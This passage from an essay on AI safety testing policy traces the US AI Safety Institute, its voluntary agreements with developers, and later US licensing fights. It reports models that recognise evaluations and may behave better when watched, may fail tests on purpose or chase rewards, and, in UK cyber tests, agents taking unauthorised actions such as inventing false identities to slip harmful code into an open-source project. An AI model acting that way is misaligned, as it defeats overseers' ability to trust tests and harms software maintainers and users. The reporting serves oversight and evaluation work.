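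Tests can only reveal the risks they cover. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged that only two of the 47 British cyber tasks required expert skill and that none matched the level of a government hacking team. UK AISI said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

In March 2025, after Kelly left, Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify when it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in tests harder to trust, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than it would with real users.

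The 2024 hacking puzzles were less exposed to this problem, because recognising a puzzle does not help a model solve it. A model could still fail on purpose, and then a low score would not be reassuring. Training may make the problem worse. In July 2026 Apollo Research asked whether visible misbehaviour was falling because models were better aligned or because they were better at doing whatever they believed their grader rewarded. It found that the reinforcement learning used on production models, which trains them through rewards, made them seek rewards more.

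It is also uncertain how far test scores predict real-world harm. Both 2024 technical reports suggested laboratory studies in which people would do practical biology tasks with AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

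The trial suggests that a high score on biology questions does not prove a model would help a beginner make a weapon. It does not rule out a modest effect, and the results might be different for trained biologists or newer models. Speed is also a problem. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 on models from mid-2025, whereas a pre-deployment test has to be finished before the company releases the model.

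## Whether voluntary access was enough, too little or too much

Testers can only give early warning about a model if its developer lets them examine it, and Kelly could not force developers to do so. At the Washington AI Network event in August 2024, a newly hired government technologist asked her whether engineers might one day see a federal label certifying that a model was unbiased, similar to a drug approval. "We are not a regulator, we are a voluntary organization," Kelly said. She thought her staff could do a lot on a voluntary basis. As an example of pressure without compulsion, she mentioned a Stanford project that was getting companies to publish more about how they trained and tested their models, and then ranking them.

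She held that the companies wanted to avoid a disaster as much as anyone, and that outsiders could hold them to account if they published enough. Reich adds two self-interested reasons for a company to cooperate. It can truthfully say that outsiders have tested its model, and it may be better protected against liability if the model later causes a catastrophe. He doubts that the White House found the 2023 commitments hard to negotiate. These are good reasons to expect companies to volunteer most of the time, but they are weaker when a company is behind schedule or suspects that the testers will find something bad.

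### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

On 31 July 2024 Kelly told CSIS that she had "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with the institute on tests. Twelve days later she said she was putting agreements in place with "all of the companies", and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. When the institute announced its first agreements on 29 August, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed.

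Kelly had not quite contradicted herself, because the earlier commitments were general promises to the White House and she called the two agreements "just the start". A general promise required little of a company, but an agreement with the institute had to settle how testers would access an unreleased model and who would learn what they found. The Commerce Department did not announce agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026, and Meta was not among them.

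According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would jointly study how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release and no duty on a company to act on the suggestions. If the testers found something alarming, they could tell the developer and publish their results, but the developer could still release the model.

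### The campaign to make the institute permanent

On the day of Kelly's CSIS talk, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, according to the committee's *Executive Session* (2024). The bill, by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young, would have written the institute into law without placing new requirements on companies. Two more senators from each party had joined as cosponsors. Kelly told the Washington AI Network that formal authorisation and money were the two things that would let the institute "go to the moon and back".

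Many of the companies it hoped to test agreed. Two days before the vote, more than 45 organisations wrote to the committee's leaders in support, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* reports. They quoted the institute's line about safety breeding trust. In October, ITI, a technology trade group, and ARI, an advocacy group, organised a second letter to the leaders of both chambers (ITI and ARI, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed it, as did Lockheed Martin, the National Retail Federation and several groups worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

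The signatories argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes, and that the United States risked "letting other countries write the rules". They also wanted certainty about NIST's role, which was sensible because an office without a statute depends on each new administration's goodwill. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called authorisation an "easy, bipartisan step" in the group's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*.

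Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence policy act, but it was left out after a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Young and Cantwell reintroduced it in February 2026, with the institute now under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, also included the bill's text, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. That draft stalled over a clause that would have overridden state AI laws.

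### Too little access, and nobody obliged to listen

Some people who wanted government testing thought voluntary arrangements gave testers too little access. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about Anthropic's June 2024 release of the first model of that name, complained that UK AISI seemed to have had only "maximally shallow access". The post was about the British institute and came before Kelly's agreements, but its complaint applies to any outside tester.

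If a model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, a tester with the same access as a customer cannot tell whether it could have answered. Users, who have far more time than testers, may later find a way past the refusal. The post contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn down or switch off its safety filters. But the evidence about Anthropic was indirect. The author inferred that it gave only shallow access partly because it had not mentioned anything deeper.

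Voluntary access can be much deeper than that. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers tried to break early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. So the weakness of a voluntary arrangement is mainly that the company decides each time how much access to give.

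A separate worry is that nobody has to act on what the testers find. In mid-2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* praised the technical talent at CAISI, Kelly's old office, but noted that neither the companies nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to heed it. CAISI had about $15 million that year, while its British counterpart had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In the documents published with their newest models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Since the British institute also lacks regulatory powers, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of money and staff than about the effect of compulsion.

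Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants government to have more power than Kelly asked for. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, he argued that government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism.

### Regulation by the back door

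Cruz made the opposite case on the morning the committee voted, in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the result. He called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put a small rival out of business, so the rules protect them from competition while innovation moves to China.

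In a letter that November, Cruz said the institute's draft guidance on preventing misuse was "expected to act as a regulatory framework" for companies designing models. The Senate Commerce Committee reproduced the letter in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

Paul Winfree, a budget official in the first Trump White House, went further in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024). He objected that the institute had never been authorised by Congress and had taken $10 million from a fund meant for upgrading government technology. He thought the October letter looked like an industry choosing its own regulator.

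The objection about authority is an odd reason to oppose the Cantwell-Young bill, because passing it would have supplied the missing authorisation. The charge of capture is more serious, and it fits the institute's guidance better than its tests. A start-up could ignore the tests without penalty, and the first test publicly showed how easily testers got past Anthropic's safeguards. But if enough customers pressed their AI suppliers to follow the guidance, as Kelly and Gregory Allen thought banks might, a small developer would have to follow it, even though it was voluntary and its largest competitors had helped to shape it.

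Kelly answered the charge of regulating simply by saying that the institute was not a regulator. She justified the technology-fund money by saying that her office would help the government use AI. She came closest to addressing whose interests the institute served when she pointed to its consortium, which included labour unions and civil-society groups as well as the companies.

The R Street Institute took a milder position in its 2025 advice to the White House. It too noted that the Biden administration had created the AI Safety Institute without a statute, but it wanted Congress to settle the AI Safety Institute's powers and keep NIST's approach voluntary and flexible. This was close to Kelly's position, and she and R Street differed mostly over how much danger justified the effort.

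### How bipartisan AI safety proved to be

At the August event, a POLITICO reporter asked Kelly how her work would survive a change of president, given that Donald Trump wanted to repeal Biden's order. She replied that there were "parts of AI safety that are truly bipartisan", namely preventing risks to national security and public safety, and cited the Cantwell-Young bill. In December, a month after Trump's election, she made the broader claim that AI safety was a "fundamentally bipartisan issue", according to Reuters.

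The bill was weaker evidence than she made it sound, because the voice vote hid a real disagreement. Transformer reported at the time that the committee had passed the bill with several amendments from Cruz, one of which would have required the president to stop federal agencies from advising developers to design AI "in an equitable way". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, said this amendment would destroy the bill. A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats said Cantwell had accepted it to avoid a delay and expected chances to fix the bill later, according to IT Brew (2024).

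Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute remained, but without the policy behind it. Kelly left in February 2025, and Insurance Journal quoted her farewell post, in which she said she was confident that the institute's future was bright. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies that had signed agreements with her, and leads its Beneficial Deployments team, according to her Concordia biography.

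Within weeks of her departure the press was reporting that layoffs threatened the institute. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) gave a more mixed picture. Technical staff seemed likely to keep their jobs, no company had withdrawn from its commitments, and the Republican senators Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran were resisting attempts to gut the agency. A spokesman for Cruz, by then the committee's chairman, said the institute rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". In March NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

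The office got its new name, CAISI, in June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This was a strange thing to say about the office's standards, which were all voluntary. Yet Lutnick kept most of what Kelly had built. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, which he called "demonstrable". Its new work included evaluating foreign rivals' AI and opposing regulation abroad that he considered burdensome.

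Kelly's narrower claim in August has held up well, but her December version has not. Both administrations wanted federal scientists to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. But she had also told the August audience that the institute took "a broad view of safety" that included privacy, bias and discrimination, and Republicans objected to much of that.

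### From voluntary testing to export controls

The administration's interest in testing grew sharply in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Trump's policies. Together, the agreements gave CAISI access to five companies, more than Kelly ever had.

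On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told the national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber capabilities and to design a process through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The White House cut this to 30 days after objections from technology executives and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Some of them feared that a voluntary review would become a required licence, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

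Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI, also under government pressure, at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only".

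Cruz had warned that a testing office would turn into a regulator. Something similar happened, but under a Republican president and through export law rather than the testing office. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, and that its findings appear to have had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president fought over the decision instead. Rozenshtein describes the outcome as a "standardless export letter" based on disputed technical facts and personality clashes.

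Keeping the testers' role voluntary therefore did not stop the government from intervening, but it left officials with no legal rules on what evidence to consider, what level of risk justified blocking a model, or how a company could appeal. By the time officials stepped in, the public could not check the evidence either, because in June the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. That removed much of the transparency Kelly was counting on to make a voluntary system work.

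### When a company says no

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision caused concern inside the British government. The institute had no right to access the model, so it had no agreement to enforce and Anthropic faced no penalty for refusing.

The reason for the refusal is unclear. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but the British institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5, which was restricted in the same way. A few weeks before the release, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests. All but two involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up false identities to win approval for harmful code that it was trying to slip into a genuine open-source project. The testers had deliberately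 given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, and no real harm followed. Anthropic accepted that the model's behaviour and failures in security controls had both contributed to the incidents, and it paused some outside cyber testing while it tightened containment.

That pause may have been a reasonable precaution, but it shows that testers in a voluntary system can lose access just after finding something worrying, when the public most needs them to look again. Neither side said the relationship was over, and the British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. A company can skip testing for one important model without formally leaving the arrangement.

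Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would take that choice away in the United States by requiring government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares it with two other proposals in Congress. One is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors announced in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only Schiff's would require approval before release. None had become law by early December.

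An approval law would address the complaint that developers can ignore the testers, and it could replace improvised export orders with published rules. It would also require much better tests. Kelly's institute could publish an uncertain score with a warning because the score had no legal effect. A regulator that has to approve or reject a model needs a pass mark it can defend in court, and the two 2024 tests had neither a pass mark nor the precision to support one.
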